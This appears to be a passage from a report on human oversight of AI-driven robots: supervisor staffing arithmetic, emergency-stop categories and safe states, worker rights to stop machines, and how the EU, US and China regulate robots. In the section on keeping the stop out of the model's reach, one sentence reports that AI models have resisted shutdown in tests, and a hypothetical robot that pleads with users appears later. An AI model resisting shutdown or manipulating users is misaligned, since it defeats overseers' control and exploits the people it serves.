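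None of these studies followed supervisors through months of ordinary work. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most writing on AI oversight either rests on controlled tests with artificial tasks or is largely conceptual, and research on what people do in real settings has only begun. The experiments are better evidence that attentive, instructed people sometimes fail to act than of how often they fail. The 28 per cent figure from Volvo's track can't be assumed to apply in a warehouse.

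### How many robots one person can supervise

Roboticists use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can look after. It is the time a robot can work alone, divided by the time each intervention takes, plus one:

*fan-out* = *time alone* / *time per intervention* + 1

If a robot can work for 30 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, one supervisor can handle 16 robots, a number called the fan-out. Each robot's cycle lasts 32 minutes, and helping 16 robots for 2 minutes each takes all of the supervisor's time. If she also needs a minute to understand each scene before she can help, every intervention takes 3 minutes and the fan-out drops to 11.

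The formula is only as accurate as the two times that go into it. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a study in which 20 people supervised a Boston Dynamics Spot robot outdoors. The researchers first ran the robot without human help to find out where its software had trouble. A hospital would need a similar trial in its own corridors, because a robot that works alone for half an hour in the maker's building may need help after five minutes near a busy lift.

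Robots also don't take turns to ask for help. Suppose one person supervises ten robots and requests come at random, on average one every 3 minutes. She handles one in 2 minutes on average, though some take much longer. A simple queueing model subtracts the rate of requests from the rate at which she can handle them, and gives the average time from request to resolution as

*T* = 1 / (1/2 − 1/3) = 6 minutes

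The robot spends four of the six minutes waiting and two being helped. The model somewhat overestimates the total because it assumes requests keep coming at the same rate while robots are waiting, but a waiting robot makes no new requests. If each of the ten robots works for 30 minutes between requests, correcting for this lowers the average total to about 4 minutes. With 16 robots, the corrected average is more than 7 minutes.

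In the simple model, the supervisor of ten robots is free for a third of her time. That free time keeps the queue short, so it isn't a reason to give her more robots. If two supervisors share 20 robots, each taking the next request from either group, the average time to resolve a request in the model, including the wait, falls from 6 minutes to 3.6. Urgent requests still need to go to the front, since even 3.6 minutes is a long time for a robot to block an emergency exit.

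These calculations also show why the ratios that warehouse operators and robotaxi companies advertise are hard to compare. A warehouse vehicle that needs 2 minutes of help once in an eight-hour shift has a fan-out of 241, while a robot that needs the same help every ten minutes has a fan-out of 6. Companies could call their staff supervisors in both cases, although the first group would answer occasional calls and the second would work almost continuously. A company can also improve its advertised ratio by not counting the staff who rescue stranded vehicles. A buyer or regulator should ask for the two times and the longest waits as well as the ratio.

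The supervisor's task matters too. People who used *HORUS* (2025), a mixed-reality display for managing several mobile robots, tended to send the robots to search different areas, while people who could only drive the robots by remote control often concentrated on one at a time. Both groups reported about the same overall workload, 2.43 and 2.48 on a five-point scale. One person can manage several robots if she can give them goals, but if she has to steer them, the ones she isn't steering are mostly unsupervised.

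### Remedies for inattention

Planted faults are harmless faults that a manager adds on purpose to keep people alert. Signal detection theory, which Helander and colleagues apply to robot operators, suggests why they should help. An operator sees an ambiguous movement and has to judge how much more likely it would be if the robot were dangerous than if it were safe. In simplified form, a rational operator stops the robot when that ratio exceeds

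*β* = (1 − *p*)/*p* × *C*/*M*

where *p* is the share of movements that are dangerous, *C* is the cost of a needless stop and *M* is the cost of missing a danger. If one movement in 1,000 is dangerous and a miss costs 500 times as much as a needless stop, *β* is about 2. If only one in 10,000 is dangerous, it is about 20, so the operator should want ten times stronger evidence before she presses the button. Enough planted faults to bring the rate she experiences back to one in 1,000 would bring *β* back to 2.

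A reprimand has the opposite effect. If it makes a needless stop feel ten times as bad, *β* rises from 2 to 20 even though the robot is no safer. Helander and colleagues warn that pressure to keep a production line moving can make operators too slow to stop a robot. Managers can correct this at little expense by never punishing a stop made in good faith.

The evidence that planting faults keeps people alert is mostly indirect. Fukaya notes that inspection work deliberately mixes in defective items to keep people prepared. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people stayed more alert when the automation's reliability kept changing. A hospital could test a supervisor without endangering anybody by inserting recorded video of a robot approaching a patient into her feeds. It would have to make sure she does not dismiss a real emergency as another test.

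The evidence that practice helps is stronger. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers took back control 1.00 second faster the second time than the first. Most of that gain appeared within one experiment, so the finding does not show how long the benefit lasts. Volvo's results suggest that supervisors should practise intervening, not just hear about it in a class. The Straits Times cites airlines, which train pilots in how automation can fail and encourage them to fly by hand occasionally.

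Alerts that people hear or feel also help. Drivers responded about 1.41 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual alert, although only a few studies made each comparison. A robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 2.8 metres in that time. Holding a device for another task slowed drivers' responses by 1.33 seconds, which would be a problem on a ward where nurses are supposed to watch a robot while they fill in records on a tablet. An alert helps only with faults that the robot detects. In Fukaya's tests, touch warned people earlier than sight, because the moving arm pushed their hand whether or not they were paying attention, but few workplaces could ask people to keep a hand on a robot.

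Easier controls do not necessarily improve monitoring. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), people who directed a robot arm partly with their eyes finished sooner and reported less workload than people who used a joystick. But accuracy and response times on a separate monitoring task were practically the same with either method. Reminders to pay attention also had a limited effect at Volvo, where they kept drivers' eyes on the road but did not make all of them brake or steer.

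Limits on staffing ratios follow from the queueing calculations, and similar arithmetic supports asking people to confirm only rare, high-stakes actions. If a nurse can spare ten minutes a night for approvals, she has 20 seconds for each of 30 requests, or two and a half minutes for each of four. No experiment covered here tested that policy on robots. The coding study suggests that what a request shows matters as much as how often requests come. A prompt that says only "Approve lift?" is easy to approve by reflex, but a close-up of both ends of the strap gives the nurse information that could change her decision.

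### Where real-time oversight can work

A designer can compare the time before harm with the time a slow responder needs, including any wait in a queue and the robot's braking time. The table makes this comparison for six tasks, using rough times.

| Task | Time before harm | Prospects for a human overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a fast arm that is about to hit someone | Under a second | Too late even for most alert people |
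| Stopping a slow arm while programming it, hand on the button | One or two seconds | Useful as a backup |
| Taking over a moving robot after an alert | A few seconds | Unreliable unless the robot slows down first |
| Choosing a route for a robot that is waiting safely | Minutes | Good, with enough supervisors |
| Approving a lift before it starts | As long as the nurse needs | Good if she can see what might be wrong and requests are rare |
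| Correcting a schedule that takes effect in an hour | An hour | Good if something draws attention to the error |

Automatic protective distances should handle the first task. Designers can change the third task most, because if a robot stops when it asks for help, the person only has to choose a route instead of taking over control. This works only if the robot can safely stop where it is.

Unlike a fault in the fast arm, a scheduling mistake can leave plenty of time to act but be hard to notice. Suppose fleet software decides at two in the morning to send all six of a hospital's delivery robots to charge at three, just when the laboratory expects urgent samples. The supervisor has an hour to step in, far longer than someone who must react in 1.5 seconds. But no robot has done anything odd and no alarm will sound, so she will catch the mistake only if she compares the charging plan with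 the laboratory's list. The software could show her the two side by side.

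## Whether stopping a robot makes it safe

Almost every version of human control relies on someone being able to stop the robot. The EU's AI Act calls for a stop button or a similar procedure, and China's guidelines require a way to pause or terminate what a robot is doing. But the stop itself can injure someone, even if a supervisor presses the button in time. Although stopping a factory arm usually makes it safer, stopping a robot that is balancing on two legs or holding a patient may make it more dangerous.

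### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, summarises them for its customers.

| Category | Power to the motors | Effect on a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | The brakes clamp, and the arm may leave its planned path |
| 1 | Stays on until the arm has stopped, then goes off | The motors slow the arm in a controlled way, then the brakes hold it |
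| 2 | Stays on | The motors slow the arm and keep it still |

A category 0 stop needs the least equipment because it only cuts the power. A category 1 stop is gentler but needs the motors and their controls to keep working a little longer. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* gives the example of a mill that rolls metal sheet under high tension. If the power goes off at once, the tension stays in the sheet and may break it, whereas a category 1 stop lets the mill release the tension gradually. A category 2 stop leaves the machine ready to move again, and Control Design notes that it may not be used as an emergency stop.

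A person triggers an emergency stop through a dedicated device, usually a red button, whereas a protective stop is automatic. The robot maker ABB's *Safety manual for robot* allows either kind to be category 0 or 1. The catalogue entry for ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006) indicates that under ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, the button, once pressed, stays in until someone resets it by hand.

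Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a set of company rules, requires every robot cell to have both kinds of stop. Each must halt the robot's motion and any other hazardous functions in the cell. A robot arm that has stopped moving can still burn someone if its welding torch is lit.

### When stopping does harm

Cutting the power to a two-legged robot usually makes it fall. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, the report of a study group at the engineers' association IEEE, put the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. To estimate how hard it lands, treat it as a stiff, uniform rod of length *L* that tips over around its feet. The top of its head then reaches the floor at

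*v* = √(3*gL*) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.63) ≈ 6.9 metres per second

or about 25 kilometres per hour. If the robot is leaning by 5 degrees and not yet moving when its joints lock, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds. A real robot might crumple and land more softly, but few parents could pull a toddler out of the way in that time.

As an illustration, Prather and Keller suggest a safety zone whose radius equals the robot's height, extended to allow for its speed. Even when the average humanoid is standing still, this zone covers more than 8 square metres, most of a small bedroom.

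A delivery robot can do harm by standing still. Control Design recommends a category 0 stop in a fire, which cuts the power immediately, because people have to get out quickly. That makes sense for a machine bolted to a factory floor, but a hospital fire alarm that cut the power to every delivery robot could leave heavy cabinets with locked wheels across the escape route. The robots should clear the corridor before they stop, and staff need a brake-release handle so that they can push an unpowered robot aside.

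### What counts as a safe state

A safe state is one in which the robot can remain until help arrives without posing an unacceptable risk. Which state is safe depends on what the robot is doing.

| Task | After an immediate power cut | A better safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Welding in a fenced cell | The arm brakes behind its fence | The same, with the torch off |
| Carrying a box on two legs | The robot falls with the box | Box on the floor, robot crouching or seated |
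| Delivering along a corridor | The cabinet may block the way | Parked in a bay, with brakes that staff can release |
| Lifting a patient | The patient drops or hangs in the air | Patient on a bed or chair, with no weight on the arms |

Some states are safe only for a while. A patient can hang in a sling for a minute but not for an hour, so the definition of a safe state needs a time limit as well as a position.

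No organisation knows enough to define these states alone. The maker knows how the brakes behave and which way the robot tends to fall, while the deployer knows that a corridor is an escape route or that a resident has a bad hip. The maker should list the safe states the robot can reach and the conditions for reaching them. The deployer should then choose one for each stage of each task, and keep the robot away from tasks that have none. This severely restricts a general-purpose humanoid, because its owner may ask it to do things that nobody has assessed. But without this restriction, a person who presses the stop button cannot know what will happen.

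### Robots that must keep their balance

Most robot safety standards assume that the robot is fixed to the floor or stands on a stable base. Engineers conventionally consider such a robot safe when its joints are locked and its power is off. Prather and Keller point out that a humanoid in that state may still topple. Standards also commonly forbid stops that create new hazards, but a walking humanoid may have to take another step or swing its arms before it can stand still, and could hit someone while doing so.

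They suggest that a future standard could grade robots by how they respond to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power.

| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | All power goes off immediately |
| 1 | Brakes absorb the robot's energy |
| 2 | The robot curls up, whatever is around it |
| 3 | The robot checks its surroundings and moves to a safe state, in some designs on reserve power |
| 4 | The robot always works in such a way that a collapse would not endanger anyone nearby |

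Level 3 requires the robot to perceive and plan just after something has gone wrong. Level 4 avoids this, since the robot is already in a position from which it can fall harmlessly. But if people are standing on every side, no direction is harmless, so a Level 4 robot would have to stay out of crowded places.

Proving that any of this works is difficult. Engineers usually rate safety functions in dangerous failures per hour, but whether a robot keeps its balance depends on the floor, the load and the movement it was making. Prather and Keller think a success rate per attempt is a better measure. If a humanoid crouches safely in 99 stops out of 100, a factory with 50 of them, each stopping twice a day, could expect one fall a day. No standard test yet measures that success rate. The study group also recommends physical protection, such as soft contact points, a low centre of gravity, airbags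 and overhead gantries.

Prather and Keller want companies to keep gaining experience with humanoids near people, rather than hold the robots back entirely until dedicated standards exist. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, was blunter about the gap. She told a trade show that humanoids lacked even the basic red-button stop, according to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*.

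Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that robots should respond proportionately, by slowing down, rerouting or pausing, instead of defaulting to full emergency stops. Proportionate responses would reduce falls, but they should not replace the emergency stop button, because a person whose hand is caught needs the robot to stop even if its software has classified the situation as minor.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill part of this gap for industrial robots. BSI says that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots and that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around. Drafting began in July 2025, according to Novanta, a supplier involved in the work. By June 2026 the text was a committee draft, which national experts review before the wider enquiry and approval stages. European standards bodies had by then begun a parallel project to adopt it.

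Even when finished, the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. ISO leaves homes and medical uses to other standards, and plans a separate Part 2 on using balancing robots in particular applications. A care home that wants a two-legged robot will have to turn to the service-robot standard, ISO 13482. Prather and Keller note that its current edition refers to stability tests for wheelchairs. They also say that helping an elderly person out of bed goes beyond the present standard for collaborative robots.

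### Keeping the stop out of the model's reach

A stop has to work when other parts of the robot have failed, so it must not depend on the learned controller. If the red button just sends the controller an instruction to halt, the robot won't stop unless the controller receives and follows it. The button should instead act on the motors and brakes through a separate circuit, and the model should be unable to change that circuit or its software. This separation is also needed because AI models have sometimes acted against shutdown in tests.

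The stop also should not depend on a cloud connection or a distant supervisor. Designers often program a robot to stop by itself when a regular signal fails to arrive. A robot moving at 1 metre per second that waits half a second for a missing signal travels half a metre before it begins to brake. A shorter wait reduces that distance but causes more needless stops, which matter more for a robot that can do harm by stopping. The robot therefore needs instructions stored on board for reaching a safe state without help.

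Independence is much harder to achieve in a balancing robot, which needs working software to come to rest without falling. A designer could add a small conventional controller, with its own battery, that can only put both feet down and crouch. If that controller failed, the power would still go off. But if crouching takes two seconds, the robot's hand might keep crushing someone's arm for that long after the button is pressed. Cutting power to the arms immediately but keeping the legs powered would help, unless the arms are holding a person. A wheeled robot with a wide, heavy base avoids most of these problems and could work in hospitals and warehouses, where floors are mostly flat.

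### Who may press the button

Anyone in danger should be able to stop a robot, including people who have no authority to tell it what to do. Operators and co-workers need a stop button within reach and training in how to stop the robot. Kenji Urada's colleagues lacked that training.

A care recipient may be unable to reach a button on the robot's back while its arms are around her, so she needs a button in her hand and a robot that also stops when she tells it to. Bystanders in a shop need a button they can see. Some will press it as a joke, but a needless stop there usually wastes only a few minutes, and a locked or hidden button could lead to much more harm.

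Remote supervisors and makers see less of the situation, so their stops need more restrictions. Suppose a maker discovers a dangerous fault in 2,000 care robots, each of which spends 5 per cent of its time lifting someone. If the maker halts them all at once, about 100 people will be left suspended mid-lift. Letting each robot finish its current lift and blocking further lifts would usually be safer, unless the fault makes finishing more dangerous than stopping. The maker also has to secure the stop command, because an attacker who obtained it could halt the whole fleet.

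### Workers who stop the line

The International Labour Organization's main safety convention protects workers who leave a job that they reasonably believe puts them in imminent and serious danger. But walking away from a robot does not stop it, and a nurse cannot walk away from a patient in a sling. EU law suits work with robots better because it also protects workers who act to prevent serious and imminent danger to other people when they cannot reach a manager, unless they act carelessly.

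Lawyers have given American employers similar advice. An article in The National Law Review recommends that people, not AI, make the final decision to stop or restart work, and that nobody face retaliation for reporting a failure or concern about AI. Such policies have to overcome the cost of a stop, which can be large. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor wage talks end in tentative deal*, strikes at Hyundai Motor in South Korea in 2026 shut production lines for a combined 120 hours, and the industry estimated the loss at about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales. That is 460 vehicles an hour, or about 320 million won (230,000 dollars) a minute. Stopping one line for safety would cost far less, and lost sales are not lost profit, but a worker who is unsure whether a humanoid is misbehaving will know that someone is keeping track of lost production time.

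Those strikes were partly about robots. Hyundai plans to use Atlas humanoids, made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028 and later at other plants. In January 2026 the Korean union warned that "not a single robot using new technology" would enter the workplace without an agreement between labour and management, as Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026) reported. The company said robots would mainly do repetitive and dangerous tasks that people avoid, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026).

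More than 86 per cent of the union's roughly 40,000 members voted to strike, and partial strikes began in July. The union was demanding higher bonuses and a later retirement age, although Yoo (2026), in *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot*, presented the dispute as one over Atlas. Hyundai announced on 1 September that members had approved a settlement, with 61.55 per cent in favour. It commits the company to share its progress on new technology openly and to discuss the effects on employment. Neither Korea JoongAng Daily nor Reuters' *Hyundai Motor’s South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026) reports that the union gained a veto over robots. The settlement is also unlikely to affect the first Atlas robots, because the Georgia plant has no union, according to The Investor's *Nonunion workforce and rising employment temper US concerns over 2028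 robot rollout*.

The union wanted a say, before any robots arrived, in what they would be allowed to do, and no stop button provides that kind of control. Workers have a good case for it, since they will stand next to the machines and know where a line tends to jam. But this dispute was mainly about jobs and pay, and a veto that protects jobs could also keep out a robot that would spare people dangerous work. A separate agreement on safety might be easier to reach. It could settle who may stop a humanoid, guarantee that nobody is punished for stopping one in good faith, and give workers a say in when it restarts.

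### Starting again

Resetting an emergency stop button should only make a restart possible. Someone then has to start the robot deliberately, after finding out why it stopped and checking that nobody is within its reach. For repairs, American workplaces use lockout/tagout, in which workers cut off a machine's energy and lock the switch so nobody can turn it back on while they are inside. The National Law Review article says lockout/tagout applies to AI-driven machinery too, and that people have to carry it out.

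A learned controller may have no faulty instruction to find, and test runs can make an unsafe robot seem safe. If a fault appears in one lift out of 200, there is a 95 per cent chance that it won't appear in ten test lifts. When nobody can find the cause, the sensible choices are to keep the robot out of use or to restart it with narrower limits, such as no lifting.

One named person should make that decision and record the reasons. She needs to understand the robot well enough to refuse, and she should not be the manager whose bonus depends on the shift's output. Whoever stopped the robot should hear what she found, or they may conclude that stopping it was pointless.

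### A transfer that stops halfway

Suppose a 70-kilogram woman lives with her daughter. Every morning a care robot on a wide wheeled base lifts the woman from her bed in a sling and carries her to her wheelchair. One morning the daughter hears a crack from one of the robot's arms and presses the red stop button while her mother is between the bed and the chair, 60 centimetres above the floor.

If the arms went slack, she would hit the floor in about a third of a second, at 3.4 metres per second. The arms therefore need brakes that close automatically when the power goes off. With those brakes she hangs in the air, which is better than falling but not safe for long, because the sling presses on her body, she may panic, and the crack may mean that the arm is about to give way.

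The daughter needs a second control that lowers her mother slowly for as long as she holds it down. It should work without the learned controller or the internet, as the emergency lowering device on an ordinary patient hoist does. Gravity supplies the energy, so a small backup battery, or none at all, would be enough. Where the mother should end up depends on when the robot stopped:

| Moment of the stop | Safe state | What the daughter does |
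|---|---|---|
| Before the sling takes her weight | Lying in bed | Unhooks the sling |
| Just above the bed | Lying in bed | Lowers her |
| Between bed and chair | Sitting in the chair, if the base still rolls safely | Pushes the robot slowly to the chair, then lowers her |
| The same, but the base is stuck | Lying on cushions on the floor | Lowers her and calls for help |

The daughter should practise this with an empty sling before the robot lifts her mother. A remote supervisor could talk her through it, but only if the connection works. Her mother's button should stop the lift in the same way. If her mother says "stop" because she is frightened, she almost certainly wants to come down, not hang there.

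Afterwards the daughter should not be able to restart lifting, since she cannot tell whether the arm will hold. A technician named by the maker has to inspect the arm first, which could take days. Her mother will still need to get out of bed during that time, so the household needs an ordinary hoist or a carer on call, or the daughter will be tempted to ignore the next crack.

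## How control duties and red lines are enforced

A daughter who hears a care robot's arm crack as it lifts her mother can stop the robot, but she could not have found the weakness when she bought it. She relied on others to check the arm before the sale, to notice if the robot changed afterwards, and to pay if it hurt her mother. The European Union, the United States and China divide this work differently, but in all three the maker does much of the checking.

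### Before sale in the European Union

Conformity assessment is the check that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. For most robots, the maker does this alone. Under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, the maker assesses the risks, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. The maker must keep the file for ten years, but authorities see it only if they ask for it.

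The European Parliament's summary lists six categories of product that an outside body must assess. Two are relevant to robots that learn: safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour, and machines with such a system built in. For these machines, the European Union requires the outside body to assess only the built-in system. The assessors could therefore examine the vision system that stops a humanoid without examining the controller that directs its hands.

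| Part of the robot | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Learned controller that drives the robot but has no safety function | The maker |
| Conventional scanner that detects people, built to a European standard that covers all the relevant requirements | The maker, if it chooses |
| The same scanner, if no such standard exists or the maker did not follow it | An outside body |
| Self-evolving vision system that triggers a protective stop | An outside body |

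The outside body can examine a sample of the design, audit the maker's quality system or check a single unit. Whether a maker needs that body depends largely on the word "self-evolving", which is undefined. Intertek reads it broadly, so a model that no longer learns after sale would also count. A maker that reads the word more narrowly could assess its own vision system, and an authority might not question that until after an accident.

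The list also omits some obvious dangers. Devices that lift people are on a second, less strict list, but only if someone could fall more than three metres. A robot that lifts a patient 60 centimetres is not on it, although medical-device law may require an outside check if the maker sells the robot for medical use. The European Commission can add categories after studying data on accidents and close calls. Member states had to supply those data by July 2025 and then only every five years, so the next regular batch, due in 2030, will be the first to contain much information about humanoids. A member state can raise concerns about a product sooner.

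Most humanoids come from Chinese companies, so European authorities will often deal with an importer. The importer must confirm that the maker did the assessment, and must tell the authorities if it has reason to believe the robot is unsafe. Distributors check for the CE mark, the declaration and the instructions. Neither importers nor distributors have to test the robots routinely.

### Before sale in China and the United States

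Chinese law requires makers to meet mandatory national standards, whose numbers begin with GB, but only encourages them to follow recommended ones, whose numbers begin with GB/T. The Chinese commerce ministry's export guide lists 144 standards that the national robot committee oversaw at the end of 2025. Only three are mandatory, and one is for self-balancing scooters. The other two set safety requirements for industrial robots and match the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, which ISO has since revised.

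A Chinese welding arm must meet a mandatory safety standard, while the standard for personal assistance robots is only a recommendation. Some robots also need China's compulsory product certificate, and surgical robots must be registered before doctors may use them on patients. The Chinese robot industry's certificate, the CR mark, is voluntary, though the guide says it helps companies compete and win official support.

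Where the rules require an ethics review, a committee can hold up a project before there is a product to sell, but it judges the developer's plans, not the finished robot. The November guidelines on robot research are even weaker, because ignoring them carries no penalty of its own. If the industry ministry adopts its ethics standard for humanoids, makers will have to meet it. Global Times reported that the standard would fill a gap in China's mandatory standards for these robots.

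In the United States, no federal agency approves ordinary industrial robots before sale, though surgical robots need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration. Makers and buyers mostly rely on voluntary consensus standards written by industry experts, such as R15.06. The legal pressure falls on employers, because the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires them to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury.

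To prove a breach, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must show that the hazard was recognised and that the employer could feasibly have reduced it. A published standard is good evidence of both, so even a voluntary one has some legal force. EHS Today, a trade magazine, reports that OSHA relies on these standards and the robot industry's technical reports. OSHA also has binding rules on machine guards and on cutting power during repairs, but according to The National Law Review it has issued none specifically on AI in safety programmes. Employers can't pass their duty to a vendor or an algorithm.

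The general duty covers employees, so it does little to protect a patient or shopper whom a robot knocks down. The Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't approve home robots in advance either, but it can act once one proves dangerous.

### What an inspector can verify

Once a robot is in use, labour inspectors can visit the employer, and in Europe market surveillance authorities can also question the maker. An inspector can learn a good deal in a morning with a stopwatch and a tape measure, but she has to rely on the maker's documents for other information.

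| Duty | What she can check on site | What she has to take from records |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and interlocks | Open the gate and see whether the arm stops | How often the interlock could fail |
| Protective distance | Measure the stopping distance at full speed and load | Whether an update could change the speed |
| Detection of people by a learned system | Try a few postures and kinds of clothing | How often it misses people over thousands of trials |
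| A competent person on every shift | Ask the night staff who may stop the robot, and watch that person do it | How many faults the person caught in past months |
| A stop that does not depend on the AI model | Press the button in several situations | Circuit diagrams and software design |
| A ban on claiming to be human | Ask the robot | How it answers after months with a lonely user |

The third row shows how little a visit can establish about a learned system. If the inspector steps in front of a robot 20 times and it detects her every time, she can be 95 per cent confident only that it misses fewer than 14 per cent of people in those conditions. Even a 10 per cent miss rate would be unacceptable in a light curtain, so she has to rely on the maker's trials and any work done by the outside body.

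European authorities can demand a robot's source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as the installed software in a form that people can understand. This definition suits a conventional safety program, but a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which may be billions of numbers. An inspector cannot tell from the weights whether the robot will recognise a person under a blanket, and would learn little more from the code that runs the network. The inspector could ask for test results instead, but these would cover only the tests the maker chose.

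An inspector can quickly prove that a CE mark is missing or a file is incomplete, and a country can restrict sales or order a recall over such gaps alone if they persist. Authorities might therefore spend most of their time on these cases. A company with tidy documents and a poorly trained vision system might then have less to fear than a careful company that filled in a form wrongly.

Duties on the deployer are often the easiest to check, because they concern people whom the inspector can interview. In the warehouse where nobody on the night shift is allowed to stop a vehicle, two or three conversations would reveal the problem. But the inspector has to visit at night, and she needs a rule to enforce. The requirements for high-risk AI that the European Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation will cover how makers design their machines, not whom the warehouse puts in charge of them.

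### When an update requires a new assessment

A robot can get new software every month after it passes its assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which can be digital or physical. A change counts as substantial only if it happens after sale, the maker did not foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or further measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

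Suppose a hospital hires a company to raise its delivery robots' top speed from 1 to 1.5 metres per second through software. With the same brakes, each robot needs more than twice the distance to stop. If the scanners' range is too short for that, the company has to fit longer-range ones and alter the safety program. It then legally becomes the manufacturer and has to do a new conformity assessment. If the old scanners have enough range, the change is probably not substantial.

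The definition works fairly well for changes to speed and weight but badly for changes to learned behaviour. An update that made a companion robot plead with its users, or made a care robot more likely to hand over the wrong tablets, would not count as a substantial modification because it would not require a new guard. Private owners who alter a robot for their own use are also exempt. A hobbyist could load home-made software onto a humanoid without a new assessment, even though his visitors would also be at risk.

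The maker's own updates raise the hardest problem. Planned updates fall outside the definition however much they change the robot. The original assessment is supposed to cover them, but the maker can't assess a model it hasn't trained yet. The maker could set limits on speed, force and distance that no update may alter, and would then have to repeat the assessment only to change those limits. If an outside body certified a learned safety component, the maker would normally need that body's approval for changes that affect safety.

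China's guidelines call for reassessments that would cover more of these cases, but the guidelines are advisory. American lawyers give employers similar advice in the National Law Review, recommending that they test AI safety systems under real site conditions and audit them again after any change to equipment, layout or processes.

### Logs and incident reports

Colleagues found an American worker dead after a robot had entered the area where she was working. A lawsuit alleged that several safety mechanisms had failed. Nobody saw the accident, and ISHN, a safety magazine, said it could be impossible to find out what went wrong. A good event log might have recorded the main facts, such as which gate was open, the robot's sensor readings, and whether anyone had overridden a safeguard.

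For a learned controller, the log must also include the software version and the sensor data from just before the accident. Motor commands alone can show that the arm swung left, but not whether the robot had misclassified a person as a box. Fair Observer suggests recording critical decisions, sensor failures, overrides, updates and emergency stops, but keeping only what an investigation needs. This limit matters in a home, where a complete recording would show everything the resident did.

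The Machinery Regulation already requires some safety records from self-evolving machines, and the European Union has told the Commission to add rules on logs and incident reports by August 2028. These rules must reflect the AI Act, which gives a provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, or 10 days if someone has died. Until the new rules apply, a robot maker must inform the authorities if it has reason to believe its product breaks the regulation and presents a risk. This leaves the maker some room to decide that an accident was the user's fault.

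American employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within 8 hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. They don't have to report near misses, which excludes many of the most useful events, because a robot that stops a hand's width from someone's head shows the same fault as one that hits it.

### What the injury records show

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022, or about ten a year. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, with 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, with 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. The true number is higher, because the reports leave out minor injuries and those in the many states that run their own safety programmes.

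Deaths are rarer. Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges* describes a federal study that found 41 between 1992 and 2017. A robot struck the worker in 78 per cent of cases, often during maintenance, and 83 per cent involved stationary robots. Hackaday's figure of at least 61 deaths covers a shorter period, so the total evidently depends heavily on what researchers count as a robot death.

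Insurance records include less severe injuries. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020*, about 58 per cent of claims came from contact with objects and equipment, and another 21 per cent from overexertion and similar strain. Three-quarters of the claims were in manufacturing, and about three-quarters involved robot arms in collaborative applications, where people and robots share a space. The claims show that people still get hurt sharing a workspace with robots. They don't show that collaborative arms are more dangerous than fenced ones, because the figures don't include how many people worked beside each kind.

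Safeguards often fail when people have to work around them. OSHA says that many robot accidents happen during programming, maintenance, testing, setup or adjustment, when a worker may have to stand within the robot's reach. The equipment supplier MSC describes a 2022 case in which a spot-welding robot crushed an employee who was working on it, and gives it as an example of a robot starting up during maintenance because nobody had locked it properly. An inspector can look for this kind of stopping failure by asking a technician to show how he isolates the machine.

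The investigation of the 1984 American die-casting death also showed that safety equipment can create a crushing hazard. According to OSHA, the robot pinned the man against a steel safety pole.

MSC also cites a study of 369 accidents involving industrial robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. In more than half, the robot trapped a worker under or between its parts, and about a third were collisions. The study linked most cases to workers' "irresponsible approaches". That may accurately describe what the workers did, but a careless worker usually gets hurt only when a guard is missing or the machine is live, and the employer is responsible for both.

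These figures are of little use for judging learned controllers, because they mostly cover conventional robots in factories and the records rarely include the type of software running. To find out whether AI makes robots more or less dangerous, regulators will have to add a question about software to the accident form and count the hours that robots work near people.

### Recalls and compensation

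If a European authority finds that a robot is dangerous, it can order the maker to fix it, stop selling it or recall it, even if the robot meets every requirement. This power is useful for a new kind of machine whose dangers the rules did not anticipate. A software update may correct a bad speed setting, but a robot with a weak arm has to go back to the factory, and a family that relies on it to lift someone out of bed needs another way to do that.

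The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Fair Observer notes that the new rules expressly cover software and AI systems. Someone injured by a robot could therefore claim against the supplier of a faulty controller as well as the robot's maker.

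A court deciding whether a robot was defective must consider how the robot's ability to keep learning affects it. A maker can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. That defence fails if the defect came from software or updates under the maker's control, or from the maker's failure to supply an update needed for safety. For example, if a care robot gradually learns to approach people too fast, its maker can't escape liability merely by showing that the robot approached slowly when it was sold.

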